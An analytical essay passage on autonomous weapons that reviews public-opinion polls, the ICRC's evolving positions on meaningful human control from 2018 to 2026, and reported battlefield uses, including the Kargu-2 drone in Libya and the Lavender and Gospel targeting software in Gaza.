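Medical evidence helped campaigners win earlier weapons bans, as surgeons could show diplomats a lung damaged by gas or a leg destroyed by a mine. Such evidence does not help if the objection to autonomous weapons is to the process of killing. A surgeon cannot tell from a wound whether a person or a machine selected the target, so the wound cannot prove a loss of human agency or dignity.

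The laws of war already restrict how soldiers kill as well as what injuries they cause. For example, soldiers may not pretend to surrender and then shoot an enemy who approaches, even though the bullet does the same damage as any other. However, this rule applies to conduct with any weapon, and it has a practical purpose, since nobody would accept a surrender if such tricks were common. A ban on a whole type of weapon mainly because of how it selects people to kill would be new. Without injuries to point to, supporters of a ban have relied partly on surveys to show that the public objects.

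### The surveys available in 2018

The most useful early surveys compared autonomous weapons with remote-controlled ones, since a person who rejects both may dislike weapons or war in general. According to the ICRC, Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos found in 2011 that 81% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 10% supported them. For remote-controlled drones, the figures were 53% and 35%, so autonomy seemed to add 28 percentage points to the opposition. Respondents said that humans should remain responsible, that they doubted the technology and feared for civilians, or that humans should always make life-or-death decisions. The ICRC did not give the number of respondents.

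In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group, surveyed about 1,000 people in some 50 countries. It found that 67% wanted to ban all types of autonomous weapons and 85% thought nobody should use them offensively. If their own country went to war, 71% wanted it to use remote-controlled weapons rather than autonomous ones, and 60% would rather be attacked by a remote-controlled weapon if they were the target.

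The organisers announced the results on the website Robohub under the title *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned*, but acknowledged in the article that the sample did not represent all the countries. People who choose to answer a survey on military robots are probably more interested in the subject than most, and may be more opposed. This matters less for the comparison between the two kinds of weapon, because the same people judged both.

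The polling company Ipsos surveyed 11,500 people in 25 countries in January 2017 and found 56% against autonomous weapons, 24% in favour and 19% unsure. Opposition reached 69% in Russia and 67% in Peru, but was only 45% in the United States, 36% in China and 31% in India. If public conscience just meant majority opinion, the weapons would have gone against it in Russia but not in India or China. Respondents came from an online panel, which leaves out much of the population in countries such as India.

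Verdiesen's 2017 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology compared members of the American public with military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The Dutch staff trusted autonomous weapons less than remotely controlled drones but considered the actions of both equally fair. Loss of dignity was one of the main objections, and the American and Dutch groups were similarly worried about it. This suggests that the concern is not limited to people who know little about armed forces. But the groups differed in both nationality and profession, so the study cannot separate their effects.

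### Polls since 2018

Ipsos repeated its poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019) reported 61% against and 22% in favour. Support was highest in India, at 50%, and opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which polled 20,505 adults in 28 countries, again reported 61% against. An advocacy group paid for both polls, but the earlier Ipsos poll gave broadly similar results.

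More recent American polls used different questions and got noticeably different results. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reported a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, which Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) dates to April and May 2025. Morning Consult interviewed 2,200 adults for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,397 adults.

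| Source | What respondents judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | The US developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Vigers and Lall | The same, if other nations developed them first | 53% | 32% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Ever letting AI weapons decide on their own to kill | 29% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

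The Quinnipiac question would also cover decision-support systems, so its result is not strictly about autonomous weapons. In the Morning Consult poll, 73% thought military policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI system kills a target. Only about one in eight disagreed, so some of the 29% who would let AI weapons decide for themselves must also have wanted human approval or been unsure about it. They may have misread the question, which began "Do you believe" but offered answers such as "strongly agree".

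Another American poll, of 1,976 adults, included the option of researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49% supported this option and only 21% favoured deployment. The research-only option resembles the moratorium Heyns proposed in 2013, which would have allowed research to continue.

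The age gap in American support for autonomous weapons seems to have reversed since 2017. Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, its release on the 2017 poll, reported support from 41% of Americans under 35 but only 28% of those aged 50 to 64. In the 2025 Gallup survey, older adults were more supportive. In 2026, Americans born between 1997 and 2008 opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while the oldest generation supported it by 47% to 32%. Younger people may have changed their minds, or a new generation may think differently. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results are a reason not to treat one year's figures as a settled moral judgement.

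The largest recent academic survey found more tolerance for autonomous weapons than the Ipsos polls. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries to rate six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". In every country, the lowest rating went to a system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

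One reason may be that the question described a "defense system", which probably sounds more acceptable than a weapon sent to hunt people. Respondents' belief that AI benefits society also predicted their rating of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as their principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions. Opinion about these weapons may therefore shift with people's experience of AI at work and at home, which has little to do with the ethics of killing.

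### Changing the scenario

In 2015 the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested whether people's opinions of autonomous weapons depend on the circumstances described to them. With no context, 48% of the Americans in his sample opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Among participants who read scenarios, support reached 61% when the weapons protected American troops and were more effective than the alternatives, but was 41% when they were used offensively and were no more effective, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition meant the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

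Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that about 55% of Americans opposed the weapons, replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She objected that his scenarios gave people reasons to support the weapons but no reasons, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions, to oppose them. She also thought he had measured when people set their consciences aside. Some Americans become more willing to accept torture when told in a survey that it works and that a bomb is about to explode, but this does not show that their consciences approve of torture.

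In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons without such scenarios, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He added that in politics, people hear about these weapons from officials and campaigners who frame them, so opinions formed without context may not last.

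Carpenter's objection is strong when the scenario appeals to national advantage, but weaker when the weapon would spare civilians, because that is a moral reason too. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested this in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans. Each participant read one of five versions of a story in which a commander in a UN-mandated operation against insurgents could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Participants were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but those told it was even slightly less likely than the remote-controlled drone to misidentify its target were significantly more likely to prefer it. Telling participants that officers would take responsibility for civilian deaths did not measurably increase support for the autonomous drone.

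The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition. This counts against Sparrow's assumption that public hostility is mainly about respect, on which his case for a treaty partly depends. It does not directly contradict Verdiesen's findings, because people can sincerely say that a machine would violate someone's dignity and still choose the machine if it makes fewer mistakes. But if most people would make that choice, they do not give dignity the overriding importance that Heyns gave it.

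Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond the United States. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of error affected opinion similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

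Other evidence shows that moral objections can be firmer. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common in two American surveys, although some people's attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. *Too Brutal for War* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), which studied weapon taboos more generally, found that Americans often preferred operations with weapons they considered acceptable, even when disfavoured weapons would be more effective or kill fewer people. If autonomous weapons came to be stigmatised like poison gas, better accuracy might no longer change many people's minds.

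### Opinion and conscience

The ICRC presented the surveys cautiously, writing that public opinion "does not necessarily equal public conscience". Sparrow thought such caution was warranted because the relevant public is the whole world, which no pollster knows how to survey reliably. Sparrow added that answers depend on wording, few people know much about the weapons, and opinion can change so quickly that a law based on it would keep changing too. Millar and Moon (2015) wrote in *How to Engage the Public* that asking about a particular use of a robot can also bias people's answers about whether such weapons are acceptable at all, by provoking strong emotions or making the robot seem human.

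Sparrow argued that asking experts instead does not solve the problem, because many come from the countries developing the weapons and have close links to those countries' armed forces. He proposed that the public conscience is what emerges from open debate in which people of many backgrounds must give each other reasons. A poll, by contrast, adds up individual opinions, including those that people have never had to defend.

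This gives the word "conscience" a sensible meaning, but it is difficult to use in court. Someone would have to decide whose views counted and when the debate had finished, and governments that had disagreed for years could each claim that the public conscience was on their side. A large citizens' assembly that heard both military officers and critics might come closer to Sparrow's ideal than a poll does, though it would still need members from far more countries than most surveys cover.

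The polls are more useful to a government considering a treaty, because it does not have to prove what the public conscience dictates. They are good evidence that people in many countries dislike autonomous weapons more than remote-controlled ones, and that most Americans want a human to approve lethal force. They give less support to a ban on every autonomous weapon, including missile defences, because the answers depend so much on what the weapon is for and how often it makes mistakes. American support for the weapons rises from 39% to 53% if other nations develop them first, which suggests that voters might not accept restraint for long if their country's rivals stayed outside the treaty.

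## The ICRC's 2018 position and what it means by human control

The ICRC's 2018 report grew out of a meeting in Geneva on 28 and 29 August 2017, where the ICRC and 14 outside experts discussed the ethics of autonomous weapons. Ten of the experts were academics or other researchers, including Sparrow. Three worked for UN disarmament bodies, and one, Wareham, was from Human Rights Watch. Neil Davison of the ICRC's arms unit wrote the report, adding further research, and the ICRC published it on 3 April 2018.

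The conclusions are the ICRC's own, and it noted that the participants did not necessarily share them. The report is therefore good evidence of the ICRC's views, but not of an expert consensus. Neither Arkin nor Schmitt attended, so the ICRC drew the arguments for the weapons from published work, including a paper by Arkin and one by the US government.

### One conclusion from several concerns

Different writers had raised the worries about agency, dignity, responsibility and predictability separately. The ICRC traced them all to a weaker link between a person's decision and the attack that results. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

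1. Humans must make the decisions to kill, injure and destroy.
2. An attack counts as a human decision only if the user's reasons for activating the weapon connect directly to what it then does.
3. Autonomy loosens this connection, because the user does not know exactly what the weapon will attack, or when and where.
4. States must therefore limit autonomy enough to keep the connection close.

If a weapon's results are no longer connected to its users' intentions, the deaths it causes raise concerns about dignity, because nobody has considered the people who die, and about responsibility, because nobody can justify their deaths. Predictability matters because users can intend a result only if they can roughly foresee it.

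The ICRC based its call for human control on law as well as ethics. It held that the laws of war require a minimum level of human control, since a commander has to judge an attack before it happens. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a machine deciding to kill will reject the ethical argument, but a government that cares only about legality still has a reason to accept much the same conclusion.

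The ICRC considers human control sufficient if the user's intent has a "sufficiently direct and close connection" to the consequences of a specific attack. A general intention, such as winning the battle, would not be enough. The consequences include harm to bystanders as well as to the target.

The report did not define "a specific attack", though much depends on what it means. In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC took the view that each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. Under this view, an officer who launches a weapon capable of 12 strikes must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it. Wood, by contrast, would treat everything after the launch as carrying out one decision.

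### What the ICRC left open in 2018

The ICRC wrote that its test "does not necessarily exclude" autonomy in weapons but makes limits necessary. It did not say whether the limits should take the form of a treaty.

The ICRC was cautious even about weapons that attack people. It wrote that the combined ethical concerns could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" the development and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It added that they might even limit weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. On its blog, the ICRC was slightly bolder, writing that one could argue the ethical boundary currently lay between attacking people and attacking objects.

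The ICRC also explained why it focused on the human role. Most earlier restrictions covered a particular category of weapon and its effects, but engineers could in theory add autonomy to any weapon, so a list of banned machines would soon be out of date. A rule about what people must do would last longer, though inspectors would find it harder to check.

### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

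The British campaigners at Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. They supported a ban as part of a broader argument that international law should require such control over individual attacks. This approach was useful because governments might agree on what a human had to do even if they could not agree on how to define a killer robot. Heyns used a similar phrase at the Human Rights Council a month later.

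Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, wrote that Article 36 had coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and that others had since used it in different ways. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans had to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack.

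An army that can recall its loitering munitions at any time has some control over the weapon system, but much less over each attack if nobody knows what the munitions are about to hit. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) took "meaningful human control" to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. The ICRC's test refers to a specific attack, which makes it the closest to Article 36's original wording.

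The main alternative to "meaningful human control" is the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force", from the Pentagon's directive of November 2012. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum human role that always applies, whereas "appropriate" allows that role to shrink a good deal for some weapons and missions. "Control" also suggests some power over what happens after launch, while a commander can exercise judgement entirely beforehand.

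Neither judgement nor control is enough by itself. An officer who studies an area for an hour and then launches a munition that nobody can recall has used careful judgement but has little control. An operator may have control through an off switch but be unable to use good judgement because they do not understand the symbols on their screen. In 2018 the ICRC avoided the dispute over terms by treating "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" as labels for the same thing, control that preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility. By 2026 the draft text of the expert group in Geneva required "human judgement and control", according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

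### Three kinds of control

The ICRC named three kinds of control that could keep a user's intent connected to an attack:

- **Supervision.** A person watches the weapon while it operates and can intervene or switch it off.
- **Technical predictability and reliability.** The weapon, including its algorithms, works consistently and in ways that its users can foresee.
- **Operational limits.** The user restricts the weapon's task, the type of target, the environment, how long it operates and how far it can move.

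Engineers make a weapon predictable before anyone uses it, commanders set limits when they activate it, and operators supervise it afterwards. Each of these controls can partly make up for weakness in another. A weapon that nobody can recall may be tolerable if it operates for five minutes over empty sea, but one sent out for two days needs a way to be called back.

Civilian engineers rely on the same combination. In a working paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2019) pointed out that industry standards for factory robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision or a fail-safe, for predictability, and for where and how the machine operates. The comparison shows that such requirements are practical, but they are harder to meet in war, where, unlike on a factory floor, an enemy may try to deceive the machine. The ICRC observed in 2025 that hacking,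 false signals and unforeseen encounters with enemy systems make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Some people suggested to the ICRC that a limit on the weapon's task could separate defensive weapons, such as missile defences and border guns, from offensive ones that search for targets. Others replied that the distinction is unclear in military operations, that the same law applies to both, and that an army may later use a defensive weapon to attack. The critics have the better argument, because a gun that guards a camp can later guard an advancing column. The ICRC considered the type of target perhaps the most important factor, because its ethical concerns were most acute for weapons that attack people.

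### Five cases

The ICRC did not rule on particular weapons in 2018, but its test gives a fairly clear answer for some of them.

A ship's missile defence passes this test most easily. The crew wants to destroy anything that approaches at missile speed, and over open sea that is almost always a missile, with nobody on board. Since the gun may fire before a supervisor can react, the connection between the crew's intent and the result depends mainly on the narrow task and the empty surroundings. That connection would be much weaker near a busy airport, where the crew would have to restrict the directions in which the gun could fire or leave it switched off.

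A radar-hunting munition such as Harpy could pass or fail, depending on how it is used. Suppose an officer knows of three enemy radars in a desert and launches the munition to circle for 20 minutes. The officer does not know which radar it will hit, but could name the likely targets and say why destroying any of them would help. If the munition circles for six hours, the enemy may move a radar into a village, and the officer will not have considered the villagers when deciding to launch.

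The law makes part of this officer's task easier. The ICRC accepted in 2025 that an army sending several such munitions against an air-defence network may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the attack as a whole, without showing that each radar was valuable by itself. But the officer still has to foresee the civilian harm around every radar the munitions might find, and this becomes harder with time. A short flight, an area without civilians and a way to cancel the attack would all strengthen the connection.

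The sentry gun is the most awkward case for the ICRC's test. If an operator looks at the person on the screen and decides whether to shoot, a human has chosen that target. In an autonomous mode, the gun would fire at anyone who entered a strip of land. But the strip is small, the gun does not move, and a fence may keep civilians out. A commander who switches on this mode intends the gun to kill anyone who enters the strip, so intent and consequences seem to match at least as well as they do for the radar-hunting munition.

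The connection test alone does not exclude the autonomous sentry gun. The ICRC could fairly object that the commander never considered this particular person, who might be a deserter with raised hands, but the ship's crew never considered the particular missile either. The cases differ because a person, unlike a missile, can surrender and has a claim to someone's consideration. The ICRC also needs the claim that people are owed more than objects, and in 2018 it said only that this might "perhaps" be enough to rule such weapons out.

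The opposite problem arises when an operator formally chooses each target but has only 20 seconds to judge each proposal from a machine. In that time the operator can do little more than read a label and glance at a picture, and cannot ask whether the family seen yesterday has left the building. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from the premise that simply pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. By the ICRC's test, this operator contributes too little intent, because most of the reasons for the attack come from the software.

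A missile fired at a chosen target counts as being under human control even if it flies for an hour with nobody steering it. But the person who chose the target may not foresee the consequences. If the target is a hotel occupied by soldiers, and they leave and refugees move in while the missile is in flight, the result may be further from the officer's intent than anything the ship's gun does. The ICRC noted that people may be able to deactivate some cruise missiles after launch, but that would help only if someone was still watching the hotel.

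### Is the phrase too vague?

These cases suggest that two reasonable people could apply the ICRC's test to the same munition and disagree. The ICRC never said how direct "sufficiently direct" is, and "meaningful human control" is no more exact. *Evaluating human control*, by Article 36, the campaign group that coined the phrase, called it a "placeholder" for the recognition that some capacity for human control is necessary. A government could endorse the phrase and still declare that all its weapons already comply.

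Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" can reply that the laws of war are full of open terms. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and nobody has turned those words into numbers. A loose phrase also allowed governments to begin talking before they agreed on details. These are reasonable grounds for starting negotiations with the phrase, but weak grounds for leaving it undefined in a treaty. Lawyers can use military manuals and court cases to interpret "excessive", but had no such sources for "meaningful human control". The best answer to the objection is to write down specific limits, as the ICRC later did.

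### Does control cost too much speed?

In a later position paper, the ICRC (2021) listed greater speed among the military advantages that supporters claim for autonomous weapons. A side that waits for an officer's approval before attacking may lose to one whose weapons attack as soon as they detect a target. The ICRC answered that speed also brings a risk of losing control and of escalation.

The objection is strong against a rule that a human must approve every shot, which the ICRC did not propose. Limits on the area or the type of target take no time during the attack because the commander sets them beforehand. Their main disadvantage is that they prevent the weapon from making some attacks.

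An army using a fast weapon must also meet its other duties. The ICRC argued in 2025 that nobody can choose a weapon too fast for human intervention and then use the impossibility of intervening as an excuse. If the attacker could feasibly have used a slower weapon that allowed someone to stop the strike and spare civilians, the law may require that weapon. This argument is persuasive for a planned attack on a building, but less so when a dozen incoming missiles are a minute away, because using a slower weapon is then probably not feasible.

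### What if the enemy jams the link?

To supervise a weapon and cancel an attack, an operator must be able to communicate with it, which an enemy will try to prevent. Supporters of autonomous weapons regard jamming as a main reason for making weapons autonomous. The ICRC conceded in 2018 that requiring constant supervision could make autonomous weapons less useful where constant communication is not feasible, such as underwater.

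The ICRC's 2025 paper asked for supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision is not feasible, it said, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. In 1907 states agreed to similar rules for naval mines, requiring them to become harmless if the user lost control of them.

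The ICRC did not say that a weapon must stop the moment its link fails, so an army could let it finish a 20-minute mission and then shut down. That answers a military critic who could object that an enemy with a cheap jammer can defeat any weapon that destroys itself whenever its link fails. The harder problem is that "feasible" leaves armies a lot of discretion. On a battlefield with constant jamming, a commander might say that supervision is never feasible and rely on the timer alone. Human control would then depend almost entirely on the limits on time, area and targets, which would need to be much tighter than for a weapon that someone can call back.

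### The 2021 position

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC replaced "perhaps" with a definite recommendation. It had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, but had left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. Now it asked for legally binding rules that would:

- prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
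- prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people;
- restrict all the others, for example by allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, only where there are no civilians, and only for a limited time, area and number of strikes, under effective human supervision.

The restrictions turned the three kinds of control from 2018 into possible treaty terms. The ICRC also said other measures could complement a treaty, including national moratoria on developing or procuring the weapons. Heyns had proposed a similar idea in 2013.

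The ICRC considered limits urgent partly because of where military investment was heading. It expected that, without agreed limits, future weapons would rely more on machine learning, move over wider areas for longer, attack people and a greater variety of objects, and operate in cities. Most existing autonomous weapons had none of these features, so the restrictions would have required armies to give up fairly little in 2021. The ICRC later made the same point about timing, noting that states renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 before armies had used them in battle, when nobody had to give up a weapon already in service.

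The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people was partly legal. It doubted that any target profile could cover all the ways civilians can join the fighting, or all the ways combatants can surrender or react to a wound. A person's status can also change between the weapon's activation and its attack. The ICRC found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law.

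Wood answered this kind of argument by saying that the weapon only needs to recognise clear signals of surrender. In 2025 the ICRC replied, in effect, that the signals are less clear than they seem. Some states, including Canada and the United States, treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while others, including Belgium and France, treat it as surrender. A soldier laying down a rifle may also look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC added that sending out swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds might amount to denying quarter, the war crime of fighting so that nobody survives. These are good reasons to distrust the weapons of 2025, but they are less conclusive against a future weapon that holds its fire in every doubtful case. To object to such a weapon, the ICRC would have to rely on its ethical argument.

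That objection raises a problem about where to draw the line. The ICRC wrote that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but are most acute for those that target people directly. Its ban would therefore cover a weapon that targets infantry but not one that targets tanks, although a tank usually has a crew, who would also die because sensor readings matched a profile. If dignity requires a human decision about each person, it is hard to see why being inside a tank should make a difference. The legal argument supports the distinction better, because a soldier can become protected in seconds, while a tank remains a military target from one hour to the next.

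The ICRC also answered the claim that autonomous weapons would obey the law better than humans do. It said the proper comparison is between people who use these weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen and people who use other weapons against targets they have chosen. This is right, because humans are responsible for the attack either way. The ICRC added that autonomous weapons reduce precision because their users know less about the eventual target, but this does not always follow. In Wood's example, the officer who bombs the command centre has chosen the exact building and still kills more civilians than the drone would.

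Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to be guided by the ICRC. He thought its position was nuanced and drew on the views of both the advocacy groups, some of which wanted a total ban, and the US government, which stressed compliance with existing law.

### The working paper of August 2026

Five years later the ICRC was trying to get its recommendations into a text that governments might adopt. The expert group had a draft report with a set of possible treaty elements, and in August 2026 the ICRC told its members which parts to keep. They included:

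- the description of which weapons the rules would cover;
- a prohibition on using weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- detailed measures for human judgement and control;
- requirements to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions.

The draft omitted two of the ICRC's main demands. It did not prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and it dropped a restriction in earlier versions limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed a new paragraph for each. The first would prohibit developing and using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. This wording closely follows the language states use to define anti-personnel mines.

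The proposed ban would make the sentry gun's autonomous mode illegal, no matter how small the strip of land or how good the fence. A gun that waits for an operator's decision would remain legal. The ship's gun and the radar-hunting munition could stay in service if their users respected the other limits. When an operator approves targets within seconds, that practice fails the 2018 test, but the treaty rules would not cover it because decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons.

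The ICRC explained why targets should be military by nature with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to ordinary use before the weapon strikes. The restriction would stop an army from programming a weapon to target such buses. It would not protect a school bus that looks like a troop carrier, because troop carriers are military by nature and therefore permitted targets. Protecting that school bus depends on the ICRC's other limits, especially the one that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians.

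In this paper, the ICRC wrote that the two omissions "significantly undermine" the draft's effectiveness, yet it called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations in 2027. It evidently preferred to start with an incomplete text and add the missing rules later. The risk is that governments treat the text as the most they will accept. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) repeated that it did not want to ban all autonomous weapons, only to prevent the use of "the most unacceptable ones". It added that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

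The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). On 18 November, the ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". The ban on anti-personnel weapons was still unfinished, and on 3 December *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, urged states to "revisit" a specific prohibition on them.

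## Reported battlefield uses since 2020

The main battlefield reports of autonomous weapons attacking people date from 2020 onwards, so they cannot have prompted Heyns's call in 2013 or the ICRC's in 2018. They can still help show whether those concerns were the right ones. In 2018 the ICRC knew of no armed force that had used an autonomous weapon directly against people. Since then, reports from Libya and Ukraine have described such attacks, and journalists have described software in Gaza that proposed people for officers to approve. The evidence ranges from a few sentences based on confidential sources to a computer that investigators found in the wreckage.

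### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar attacked the Libyan capital, Tripoli, in April 2019. Turkey armed and advised the opposing forces of the Government of National Accord. Those forces began an offensive in late March 2020 and had driven Haftar's troops from the area around Tripoli by early June.

The claim that autonomous weapons took part comes from the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by a UN panel that investigated breaches of the UN arms embargo. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. According to an article in The Verge that the ICRC reprinted in its online casebook, an operator can fly it by hand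 or it can steer itself by machine vision.

The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target. It reported that the retreating units faced "continual harassment" from both the piloted drones and the autonomous weapons. It also wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". That describes what the weapons could do, but the panel did not specify who or what controlled any particular attack, so an operator may still have flown the Kargu-2.

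The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel also did not write that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said the panel had implied that soldiers probably died. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "significant casualties", which The Verge applied to Haftar's forces. The panel used it for those forces' Pantsir air defence systems, so it mainly describes destroyed equipment.

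The panel, whose travel was restricted by the pandemic, based its account of the campaign on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, published analyses, social media and its own analysis. To prove a breach of the embargo, it had to show that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, and it listed this transfer among Turkey's violations. That finding did not depend on whether a person or the weapon picked the targets. The panel also listed a transfer of the Harpy, a clearer example of an autonomous weapon, but did not describe a particular attack by one.

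Ozgur Guleryuz, the chief executive of STM, the state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone used autonomous technology to attack and said that an operator pressed a button, according to the EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official Demir said that Turkey's armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both had reasons to deny the report, since Turkey stood accused of breaking the embargo. Demir was also describing Turkish procedures, so his assurance is of limited use if Libyan crews launched the drones.

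*Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, stated as fact that the UN had revealed the use of autonomous weapons. It quoted the UN panel's sentence but replaced the words about piloted drones with an ellipsis, so readers could not see that the sentence covered both kinds of weapon.

There is therefore good evidence that the Kargu-2 reached Libya, weak evidence that it selected targets there, and no direct evidence that it killed anyone while doing so. If it did attack retreating soldiers autonomously, the case would be most relevant to the protection of people who are *hors de combat*. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets, but some may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the panel reported nothing to suggest that the drone could identify them.

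### Target-generating software in Gaza

In Gaza, the reports concern decision-support systems, with human pilots and officers carrying out the attacks. Israel's military said that an AI system called the Gospel was selecting many of its targets "in real-time" and helping to reduce civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By mid-December 2023, about ten weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets. The Conversation repeated a former intelligence officer's description of the Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora, as "a mass assassination factory".

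Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, made more specific claims about another system. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They told him that:

- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and their homes as possible targets, in the first weeks of the war;
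- the army did not require officers to check why the software had marked someone, or to look at the raw intelligence;
- one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male;
- the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases, and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to an armed group.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of the errors, because a man the software had wrongly marked would pass.

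The error rate apparently came from the army's own test. Ynetnews reported that intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's output, put its accuracy at 90%, and then approved it for wide use. This figure depends on whom the staff counted as a member of an armed group, and it might have changed if the army later lowered the threshold for marking someone.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this in a written reply to the Guardian. It said it had no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or predicted whether someone was one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. The IDF also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

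The reply is mostly about what the rules require. It gives no review times or error rates, so it does not directly address the officer's account of spending 20 seconds on a target. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can order independent checks that its officers skip under pressure. One officer quoted by Ynetnews said superiors were always pressing for more targets. The denial that any AI system identifies operatives is harder to reconcile with OPB's report that the military credited the Gospel with helping to identify enemy combatants, though the wording may be OPB's.

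The Israeli military said that software helped it produce targets on a large scale, which is strong evidence that it did. The evidence about how officers used Lavender is weaker but still substantial. It comes from several people with direct experience, but they are anonymous and the army contradicts them.

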